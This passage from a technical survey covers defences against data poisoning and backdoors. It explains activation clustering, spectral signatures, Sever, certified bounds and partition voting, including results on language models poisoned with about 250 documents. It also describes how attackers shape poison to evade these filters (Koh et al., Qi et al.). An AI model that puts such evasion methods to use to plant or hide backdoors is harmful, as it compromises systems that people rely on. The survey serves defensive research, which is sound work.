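RONI failed against what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, which aims to block one particular email. A contractor might send spam full of a competitor's name and product names, so that the filter later blocks the competitor's bid. The damage appears only when that bid arrives, because the validation set contains no similar email. Backdoors present the same problem, because the defender has no test inputs that contain the trigger.

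The amount of retraining also limits this method. Even if the defender reuses the same five samples for every email, testing 10,000 emails takes at least 50,000 training runs. That is manageable for SpamBayes, which only has to count words. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, considered this much retraining infeasible for deep networks.

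### Detectors that use a network's internal features

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering looks for backdoor poison in the activations of the trained network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its output. A backdoored network classifies both an ordinary speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the trigger as speed limits. The activations should still differ, because the network recognizes the first by the features of speed-limit signs and the second by the features of a stop sign together with the trigger.

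1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by class and compress each example's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns points to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres to the middle of their points.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

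The last step is needed because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then classify that cluster's examples. Suppose $l$ of them get the label they already have, and $p$ get the most common other label. If $l/p$ is below 1, the cluster is probably poison. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. A poisoned cluster should be small, while clean classes usually split more evenly, and the most uneven clean split was 70 to 30. A third test is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but for one class of traffic signs it was 0.09 with or without poison.

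Activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when 10% of the data was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels achieved 58.61%. The method made no errors on traffic signs with a sticker as the trigger, or on film reviews signed "travelerthehorse". Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class barely affected it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a network must learn to distinguish the attacker's source class from the target class, but not digits that share a label. By the same reasoning, the method should be weaker against clean-label poison, whose images truly belong to the class they are labelled as.

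*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) scores each example instead of forming clusters. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies a similar score to each client's own data.

1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each class, record the representation $R(x_i)$ of every example at one of the later layers, and compute the class average $\hat{R}$.
3. Subtract the average from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
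4. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$, the direction in which the representations vary most.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples in each class, 1.5 times as many as the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned ones, and retrain from scratch.

The spectral score resembles subspace distance, but it is large for points far out along the strongest direction of variation rather than for points that stray from the main directions. It is designed this way because a group of poisoned points with the same trigger can create that strongest direction.

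The covariance of a poisoned class shows when this happens. Let $\epsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\Delta$ the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups. The covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma_F = (1 - \epsilon)\Sigma_D + \epsilon\Sigma_W + \epsilon(1 - \epsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

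The last term is extra variance along $\Delta$. If it is large enough compared with the natural variation, $v$ turns towards $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if $\epsilon < 1/2$ and

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. When 10% of a class is poisoned, a gap of 7.7$\sigma$ is enough. At 1% the bound rises to 24.5$\sigma$. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, but it shows why rarer poison is harder to find this way.

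They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 small training photographs. To one class they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each marked with a coloured pixel or a small X or L. In the 16 main experiments, the attack success rate was between 74.2% and 99.9% before filtering. The filter removed all the poisoned images in nine experiments. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining reduced the attack success rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In every experiment, the final rate was within one percentage point of the clean network's. The same analysis on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

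The filter discards a lot of clean data. With 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total, of which at least 7,000 are clean. Accuracy on ordinary images still stayed between 92% and about 93%. Removing this many images might do more harm in a data set with fewer examples per class.

These results come from attacks with a visible mark and a wrong label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests the spectral method on correctly labelled poison with no visible trigger. The poisoned class held 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged 135. For most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images, and for the best pair it caught about half. The poisoned and clean images were hardly separated in the network's features. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports similarly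 poor separation for a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, although Tran and colleagues had successfully removed such triggers. The outcome evidently depends on the network and the details of the attack as well as on the trigger's size.

A later variant, SPECTRE, uses an outlier-resistant estimate of the covariance to strengthen the signature. Its results are also uneven. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on poisoned data condensed into a small synthetic training set. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images in a dataset of house numbers but not in CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third image set never exceeded 50%.

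### Filters from robust statistics

The spectral score comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when part of the data is arbitrary. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to gradients. A point's gradient shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that point better. Outliers can shift the model only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction, which again produces a large singular value.

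Sever trains the model, computes each point's gradient at the resulting parameters and subtracts the average gradient. It scores each point by the squared component of this centred gradient along the top singular vector of all the centred gradients. If the scores add up to less than a set limit, it stops. Otherwise it draws a cut-off uniformly at random between zero and the highest score, removes the points at or above it, and trains again. A point's chance of removal in each round is therefore proportional to its score.

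The guarantee concerns the trained model and does not promise to catch every poisoned point. Suppose the attacker controls a share $\epsilon$ of the data, the genuine gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their average is within $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of its true value. Then, with a probability of at least 9/10, Sever ends at parameters where no small change can reduce the true loss at a rate faster than

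$$\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon})$$

where $\gamma$ is the precision of the training algorithm. The bound does not grow with the number of parameters, whereas most simple methods become less reliable as the dimension rises. For convex problems such as linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that the loss is close to the lowest possible. For neural networks, the guarantee is only that training ends near a flat point, which may be a poor one.

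In a spam experiment with 1% outliers, Sever had a test error of 7.3%, while the other filters had between 13.4% and 20.5%. The error without outliers was 3%, so the attack more than doubled the error even with Sever.

The guarantee is about loss on clean data, where a backdoored network also performs well, so it does not rule out a backdoor. Tran and colleagues tried several methods of this family, including Sever, on their poisoned images, and none could reliably detect the poison. Robust statistics helped against backdoors only when applied to the network's features.

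### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, retested both feature-based methods on CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays, with a small white square as the trigger and five training runs per setting. Clustering either flags an image or does not, so the table gives the share of poisoned images it caught. For the spectral score, the table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

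| Data | Poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Caught by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
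| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

The last column shows the highest value the spectral score could reach, calculated from the class sizes. This limit is below 1 because Tamang replaced each spectral score with its rank within the class, so every clean class also has high-ranking images, even when the target class is ordered perfectly. Compared with this limit, the spectral score was nearly perfect on the X-rays and fairly good on CIFAR-10 until half the target class was poisoned.

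At that point both methods failed. Tamang's version of clustering ignores any cluster larger than 35% of its class, because clean classes also split in two, so it flagged nothing. Tamang found no explanation for the spectral failure, but a possible one follows from the formula. When half the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the two groups. They are equally far from it along $\Delta$, in opposite directions, and squaring removes the sign. Tran and colleagues' proof excludes this case by requiring $\epsilon < 1/2$.

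Tamang also ran both methods on clean data. On CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two of the five training runs, and none in the other three. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a defender should repeat the training before treating a flagged cluster as evidence of an attack.

Code models are a harder test. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in Python functions so that a model would describe the functions as harmless. The triggers were a fixed piece of dead code, dead code generated by a random grammar, or changes adapted to each function. The usual setting, which follows earlier work on code, scores examples along the top ten singular vectors instead of one and removes a share of examples equal to 1.5 times the poison rate. Le and colleagues compared it with 28 other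 combinations of model, number of vectors and share removed, including the closest equivalents of the usual setting.

In five of nine attack scenarios, a setting other than the usual one left a lower attack success rate. (Le and colleagues count six, but in one of these both settings reduced the rate to zero.) With the grammar-based trigger and 5% poison, the usual setting left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best one reduced it to 4.29%. At 10% poison, even the best setting left it at 99.02%. These figures are favourable to the defence because Le and colleagues identified the best setting by measuring the attack success rate afterwards, which a defender without the trigger cannot do.

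The number of vectors mattered most when poison was rare. At a 1% poison rate, settings with ten or more vectors left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for settings with three or fewer. When the poison's signature is weak, it is probably not the strongest direction in the data, so a single vector doesn't capture it. At higher poison rates, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the average attack success rate remained above 75% in both groups.

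How far such results extend to newer attacks depends on whether the poison still separates from clean data in the features. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured this for ten attacks on image classifiers. Fixed patches and blended patterns left a strong trace in the features, while clean-label attacks and attacks designed to avoid separation left a weaker one. Some of the attacks with weaker traces were also unreliable. With 0.3% poison, an adaptive patch attack succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% of the time on the other three data sets. An adaptive blended pattern did better, at 54% to 88%, so an attack that separates weakly can still be effective.

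### Setting the threshold

Suppose a training set has 10,000 points, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender removes the 5% with the highest anomaly scores. If those 500 points include 90 poisoned ones, the defender has also removed 410 clean points and left 10 poisoned ones. The false positive rate is 410 out of 9,900, or 4.1%, and the poison rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

Removing 10% instead would take out another 500 points to catch at most 10 more poisoned ones, discarding at least 49 clean points for each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the last 10 can do. Tran and colleagues' network was safe with 57 poisoned images left. But Le and colleagues tested a newer code model, Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poison rate, and the fixed trigger still worked every time after filtering, even though more than 99.9% of the remaining examples were clean.

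The share of poison caught can be a misleading way to choose a threshold. Catching 90% of 100 poisoned points leaves 10, but catching 90% of 5,000 leaves 500. Across all of Le and colleagues' settings, the defence's success had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the share of poison caught, but 0.76 with the share of clean examples in the remaining data. A defender can calculate either share only in a trial with planted poison, where the poisoned examples are known.

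Removing the same percentage of points from every class can also leave poisoned points behind, even with a good detector. Suppose the 9,900 clean points form ten equal classes and all 100 poisoned points carry one label. That class has 1,090 points, and removing its top 5% takes out about 55. Even a perfect detector would leave about 45 poisoned points and remove about 450 clean points from the other nine classes. A single threshold for the whole data set avoids this, but only if scores are comparable between classes. Otherwise the defender has to remove a larger share of each class than the attacker could plausibly have poisoned.

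Some detectors provide a better stopping point than a fixed percentage. The RONI experiment showed a clear gap between 4.4 and 6.8 errors, and Sever stops when the scores show no unusual variance. If a trusted clean sample exists, the defender can score it too and set the threshold by how many clean points it wrongly flags. Chen and colleagues recommend such a sample for calibrating the silhouette score. The sample needs to include rare but legitimate cases, or the filter will remove them from the training set.

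### A few hundred poisoned documents

Rare poison is a much harder problem with language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

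At the lower of these rates, false alarms far outnumber correct detections. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million clean documents. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 155,000 of these and at most 250 poisoned ones. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be below two in a million.

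Discarding 155,000 documents out of 155 million is acceptable, however, if nobody has to read them. The more serious difficulty is catching enough of the poison. The attack failed with 100 documents, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. But the attacker could then plant 625 documents so that about 250 got through, or 2,500 if the filter caught 90%. Even 2,500 is a tiny part of the data, and the number needed would not grow with the size of the model.

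The detectors described above also transfer poorly to this setting. Pretraining text has no class labels, so there are no classes to centre or cluster. If the defender treated the whole collection as one class, Tran and colleagues' condition would require a gap of about 1,900$\sigma$ between poisoned and clean documents. Methods based on features or gradients also need a trained model before filtering and another training run afterwards, which takes a lot of compute at this scale. A gibberish filter might catch these documents, but not poison written in fluent text. The researchers also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and there too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

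Fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples, followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Filtering is more practical for fine-tuning sets because they are small enough to inspect more closely and their examples have a known purpose.

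The experiments do not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. Backdoors that produce more complex behaviour might also require more poisoned documents.

### Matching the detector to the data

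The table lists what each detector suits and where it is weak. "Clean reference data" means trusted examples beyond the training set itself.

| Detector | Suitable data | Clean reference data | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Numerical features, with one compact group per class | Optional; prevents poison from shifting the centroid | Large deviations in a few of many features |
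| Slab score | Two-class data with well-separated centroids | Optional, for the same reason | Deviations at right angles to the line between centroids |
| Training loss | Labelled data with isolated wrong labels | Optional; a model trained on clean data cannot fit the poison | Poison that the model has learned, including successful backdoors |
| Subspace distance | Data with strongly correlated features | Optional; keeps poison out of the subspace | Poison inside the subspace, or concentrated enough to change it |
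| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | Classes with several groups and a meaningful distance between points | Optional; prevents poisoned points from serving as neighbours | Tight groups of more than $k$ poisoned points |
| Reject On Negative Impact | Small data sets and models that train quickly | Needs mostly clean training and validation samples | Focused attacks, backdoors and the cost of retraining |
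| Activation clustering | Labelled images or text used to train a neural network | Not required; helps to calibrate the silhouette score | Poison that resembles its class in the features, or fills too much of it |
| Spectral signatures | Labelled data used to train a neural network | Not required; needs an upper limit on the amount of poison | Very rare poison, weak separation, or poison in half the class |
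| Sever | Regression and classification with a gradient for each point | Not required; needs a limit on normal gradient variance | Backdoors that leave the loss on clean data unchanged |

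## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who knows how a filter scores points can choose poisoned points that score low, so a filter that removes every poisoned point in one experiment may remove none in the next. Testing it on more known attacks does not show that it will stop a new one. Researchers have therefore calculated the most damage that any attack could do to a filtered model and designed attacks against particular filters.

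### An upper limit on the damage

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) contains the most favourable result for data sanitization. The defender removes every point outside a feasible set $F$ and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker knows the full procedure and all $n$ clean training points, and adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned points to make the classifier worse overall.

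Their limit follows from a short argument. Loss is never negative, so the loss on the clean points is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned points together. Training minimises that total, so the total cannot exceed what any other model $\theta$ would give. Against a fixed $\theta$, the attacker can do no worse than put all the poison at the one allowed point where $\theta$ has its highest loss. For every $\theta$, the worst-case test loss is therefore at most about

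$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

and the $\theta$ with the lowest $U$ gives the tightest limit. Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in $F$. Even 30% poison then cannot push the loss above $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$. If the worst allowed point had a loss of 10, the limit would be 3.03, which is useless.

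Steinhardt and colleagues minimised $U$ by alternating between finding the worst allowed point for the current model and adjusting the model to fit that point better. Together, these points form an attack, so the method also shows how close to the limit an attacker can get.

The word "about" covers two assumptions. First, test loss must be close to training loss on clean data, which requires enough data and some regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Second, removing outliers must leave the clean data much as they were. This second assumption is demanding, because the thresholds in the plotted examples sat at the 70th percentile of the clean data. The argument also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. It limits only the average loss on ordinary inputs, so a model could contain a backdoor and still be well within the limit.

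Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centroids, which a real defender would not have, and combined centroid distance with the slab score. They tested two image tasks, telling handwritten ones from sevens (MNIST-1-7) and dogs from fish (Dogfish). With 30% poison, the calculated upper limits on test error were 7% and 10% respectively, and none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, however, 3% poison that passed the same filter raised the error from 12% to 23%.

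The difference comes from how tightly the filter constrains the attacker. The ones and sevens are well separated, so a point labelled "1" cannot be placed far towards the sevens without crossing a threshold. The reviews have 89,527 features, one per word, and most are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. These features enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes apart, so the attacker has more points to choose from.

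A real defender has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, this made little difference on the image tasks. With 30%, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attack put almost all its poison in one place, which pulled a centroid towards it and rotated the line between the two centroids. The slab score then measured distance along the wrong direction and let through points far on the wrong side.

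### Attacks that pass five detectors

The same three researchers, Koh and colleagues, then designed attacks to evade such detectors. They let the attacker add at most 3% poisoned data and had the defender discard 5% of each class. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure, but not which of the five detectors from the previous section the defender would use. An attack succeeded only if it substantially raised test error against all five. This assumes the attacker knows a lot, but the researchers argue that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

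Tightly grouped poison tends to pass the loss, subspace and nearest-neighbour detectors. The two centroid-based detectors are more stable, but this also makes their feasible set predictable, so an attacker can search inside it for the most harmful points:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F_\beta} L(\hat{\theta}; D_{test}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p), \quad |D_p| = \epsilon |D_c|$$

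Grouping the poison does not weaken the attack on two-class logistic regression or support vector machines (SVMs, the linear classifiers in the experiments by Koh and colleagues), as it might if the most damaging points lay far apart. Koh and colleagues proved that if any set of poisoned points produces certain model parameters, copies of just two points, one per class, produce the same parameters without using more poison.

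For an SVM, the reason is that each poisoned point that affects the parameters does so in proportion to its features. Ten such points with the same label therefore have the same effect as ten copies of their average. If the feasible set for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, the average also passes the filter. The theorem treats the feasible set as fixed, although in practice it shifts when the poisoned points move. Discarding exact duplicates would not help the defender much, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

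The search is still difficult, because every change to the poison changes the trained model. Koh and colleagues developed three ways to approximate it:

- The influence attack estimates how a small movement of each poisoned point would change the trained model, and moves the points step by step towards higher test error.
- The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts from decoy parameters, a model that makes many test errors but still fits the clean training data fairly well. It then looks for poison that would make training end at that model.
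- The min-max attack repeatedly adds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, but only if its loss under the decoy parameters is low. If training ends near the decoy, the poison then passes the loss detector as well.

On the Enron spam-filtering task, the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% test error, the min-max attack took 28 minutes and the KKT attack took 27 seconds. The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB.

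| Data set | Training points | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged | Influence |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% | Influence |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% | Min-max |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% | Min-max |

On Enron, 3% poison is about 124 emails. The defender discards about 213 emails, enough to remove all the poison, but most of those discarded are genuine. The results for the image tasks agree with the earlier limits, which had shown that no attack could do much damage on these tasks at such low poison rates. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text tasks are easier to attack because they have more features and less separation between classes.

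An attacker with 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because of the loss function. If the defender could minimise the number of mistakes itself, that attacker could add only about 3.1 percentage points of training error. This is computationally hard, so in practice classifiers minimise a smoother loss that can grow without limit, and a few data points on the wrong side can outweigh many ordinary ones. Centroid distance was the essential filter because it limits how far away such data points can be. The slab and loss detectors each reduced the attacks' effect by a few percentage points, and the subspace and nearest-neighbour detectors reduced it by almost nothing.

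Attacks from earlier work did much worse against the same filters. An older gradient-based attack never raised the error on Enron above 10%, and the 2017 version of the min-max attack reached 10.0% when the defender used the loss detector. A filter's success against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is therefore weak evidence that it will stop one that was. But the new attacks depended partly on the attacker knowing how the defender trained the model. When the defender used a different loss function, or made only one pass over the data, the loss detector reduced the damage considerably, while the other four detectors did little better than before.

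All these models were linear. Changing the random seed can lead a neural network's training to a different solution, so Koh and colleagues could not say whether their attacks would still work on neural networks. They also doubted that better outlier detectors would be enough, because even a perfect model of genuine data cannot always stop an attacker from choosing plausible points that together skew the result.

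### Backdoors without a separate cluster

Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on poisoned and clean images being separable in a network's internal features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed backdoors to prevent this separation. Their attacker controls a small part of the training set but has no other influence over training.

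In an ordinary backdoor attack, every image with the trigger carries the target label, so the network learns that the trigger alone decides the class. This produces a strong signal that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. Qi and colleagues changed the attack in three ways. They added images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, which forces the network to use the rest of the image as well. They used a weak trigger in training and a stronger one at test time, so that the backdoor still works. They also put different parts of the trigger on different images, so that the poisoned images have less in common.

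In the blended version, the trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. Qi and colleagues cut the picture into 16 pieces and laid a random half of them over each training image at 15% opacity. At test time they used the whole picture at 20% opacity. In the patch version, they put one of four semi-transparent patches on each training image and two opaque patches on each test image.

The blended and patch versions were both tested on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set. The blended version also used 150 correctly labelled trigger images, and the patch version used 300. Without any filter, the attack success rate was 76.5% for the blended version and 97.5% for the patch version. The table compares them with six ordinary backdoor attacks. SCAn is another filter that looks for groups in the features.

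| Filter | Poison removed, six ordinary attacks | Poison removed, blended | Poison removed, patch | Success after filtering, blended | Success after filtering, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

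SPECTRE's results show the danger of testing only on existing attacks. It removed nearly all the poison in six quite different attacks, along with 0.2% of the clean images, but almost none in the two designed to evade it. The older filters were unreliable even against ordinary attacks at this low poison rate. Activation clustering, for example, found no poison in two of the six.

Hiding the poison also lowered the attack's success rate before filtering. Without the correctly labelled trigger images, the blended attack succeeded 89.0% of the time before filtering, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and cut the success rate to 9.1%. With 450 such images, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, but the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time even before filtering. Adding more poison does not solve this, because both versions became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images approached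 1,000.

Poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best dividing line through the features. A better filter might find that difference without this information. The attacks may also need adjusting for each data set, since the adaptive patch attack that Tajalli and colleagues tested worked on only one of four.

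### How far the indistinguishability argument reaches

Khaddaj and colleagues also make the broader claim that no filter can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions. They support it with examples, such as the cats in hats, but do not prove it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers a different threat and proves that a malicious trainer can backdoor a model so that it looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Filtering the training data does not help against this threat, because the attacker does the training.

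The examples establish less than the general claim might suggest. The tennis-ball example involves no poisoned data for a filter to remove, and it shows a weakness in the classifier that data sanitization was never meant to fix. The hats are a real poisoning attack, but the example works because the pictures are correctly labelled. A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign is mislabelled whatever is stuck to it, so a defender who can check labels can catch it. This assumes that labels should match what a person sees, which is a safe assumption for most operators.

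Each kind of filter fails when its assumption is false. Filters that look for small triggers fail when the trigger is a large object such as a hat, and filters that look for separate groups in the features fail against the attacks by Qi and colleagues. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Correctly labelled poison can break that assumption, because the network may learn real features of the class from it.

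Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, has the advantage that an attacker cannot break it for free. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with some feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ others with it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

For an effective backdoor, $g$ is low without any poison and high with all of it, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

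To measure this, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 training set, and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another and removed the 10% of images that appeared in such groups most often. Across eight attacks, this restored accuracy on images with the trigger to between 83% and 85%, from as low as 11% without a filter. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

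Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight cases, on both kinds of image. The new method did clearly better in the other two, which used a simple form of correctly labelled poison. In the harder of these, its accuracy on triggered images was 84.7%, compared with 71.3% for inverse self-paced learning.

In one case the assumption failed at first. With 5% of the training set poisoned, half the set already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. A backdoor has to be strong at some value of $k$, but that value may differ from the one where the method measures it. Training on random subsets of 30% fixed the problem, and the researchers also removed 20% of the images instead of 10%. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would not know this. None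 of the eight attacks was designed against this filter, so it has not yet been through the kind of test that SPECTRE failed.

### What trusted data can fix

A defender may be able to check a few hundred examples by hand and compare the rest with them. This could help considerably, because in experiments by Steinhardt and colleagues, heavy poisoning of the image tasks succeeded only when the defender had to estimate the centroids from poisoned data.

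A few examples are enough to estimate a centroid. In the earlier illustration with 784 independent pixels, a typical clean image lay 28 units from its class centroid, but the average of 100 trusted images would be only about 2.8 units from the true centroid. Computing the centroids from a small trusted sample should therefore stop an attacker from moving them.

A trusted sample does not make a weak detector strong. The attack on IMDB nearly doubled the error even though the defender knew the true centroids, because the filter accepted points too far from them. A stricter filter would give the attacker less room, but it would also reject genuine examples unlike anything in the trusted sample. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can defeat attackers without this loss. Hand-checking can also fail, because correctly labelled poison may look harmless to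 the person checking it.

### Voting over partitions of the data

A defender can also limit how many predictions poison can change, without trying to recognise the poison itself. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data, train a separate classifier on each part, and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. This resembles the micro-models of Cretu and colleagues, but the vote decides the final prediction rather than which training points to keep.

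1. Assign each training example to one of $k$ parts by a rule that depends only on that example. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by $k$.
2. Train one classifier on each part, with a fixed order of examples and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.
3. For a new input $x$, count the votes $n_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and return the class with the most. The lower-numbered class wins a tie.

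Adding or removing a training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The prediction $c$ therefore cannot change as long as the attacker adds or removes at most

$$\bar{\rho}(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c} \left( n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c] \right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

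examples, where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 50 classifiers vote for the winner and 11 for a runner-up that would lose a tie, the guarantee covers 9 examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one.

The guarantee makes no assumption about what the poison looks like, and it applies to neural networks. The defender can calculate it from the training set, poisoned or not, because the theorem holds for any training set. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not already fool a model trained on clean data. The tennis ball would still work because it already fools such a model.

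The table shows the number of added or removed examples at which half the test images were still classified correctly and covered by the guarantee. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Data set | Parts | Examples covered | Share of training set | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 0.05% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 0.02% | 70.2% |

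On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers nine examples, far fewer than the 150 mislabelled images that Qi and colleagues used, and accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below the 92% of their ordinary network. Each of the 50 classifiers learns from only about 1,000 images. Splitting the data further does not help, because the classifiers become too inaccurate to agree. With 250 parts, the guarantee fell to five examples and accuracy to 55.7%. Attacks larger than the guarantee covers may still fail, but they could also succeed.

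The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels, for example when the operator trusts the images but pays strangers to label them. The classifiers can then all share features learned from the full set of images without using the labels. For half the CIFAR-10 test images, this version withstood 392 changed training labels, and its accuracy was 89.0%.

Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that this approach can scale to realistic data, because accuracy often depends on features that occur in only a few examples, and dividing the data leaves most of the classifiers without those examples. To use the data more efficiently, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several classifiers on each example and proves stronger guarantees. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture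 is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Large improvements would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

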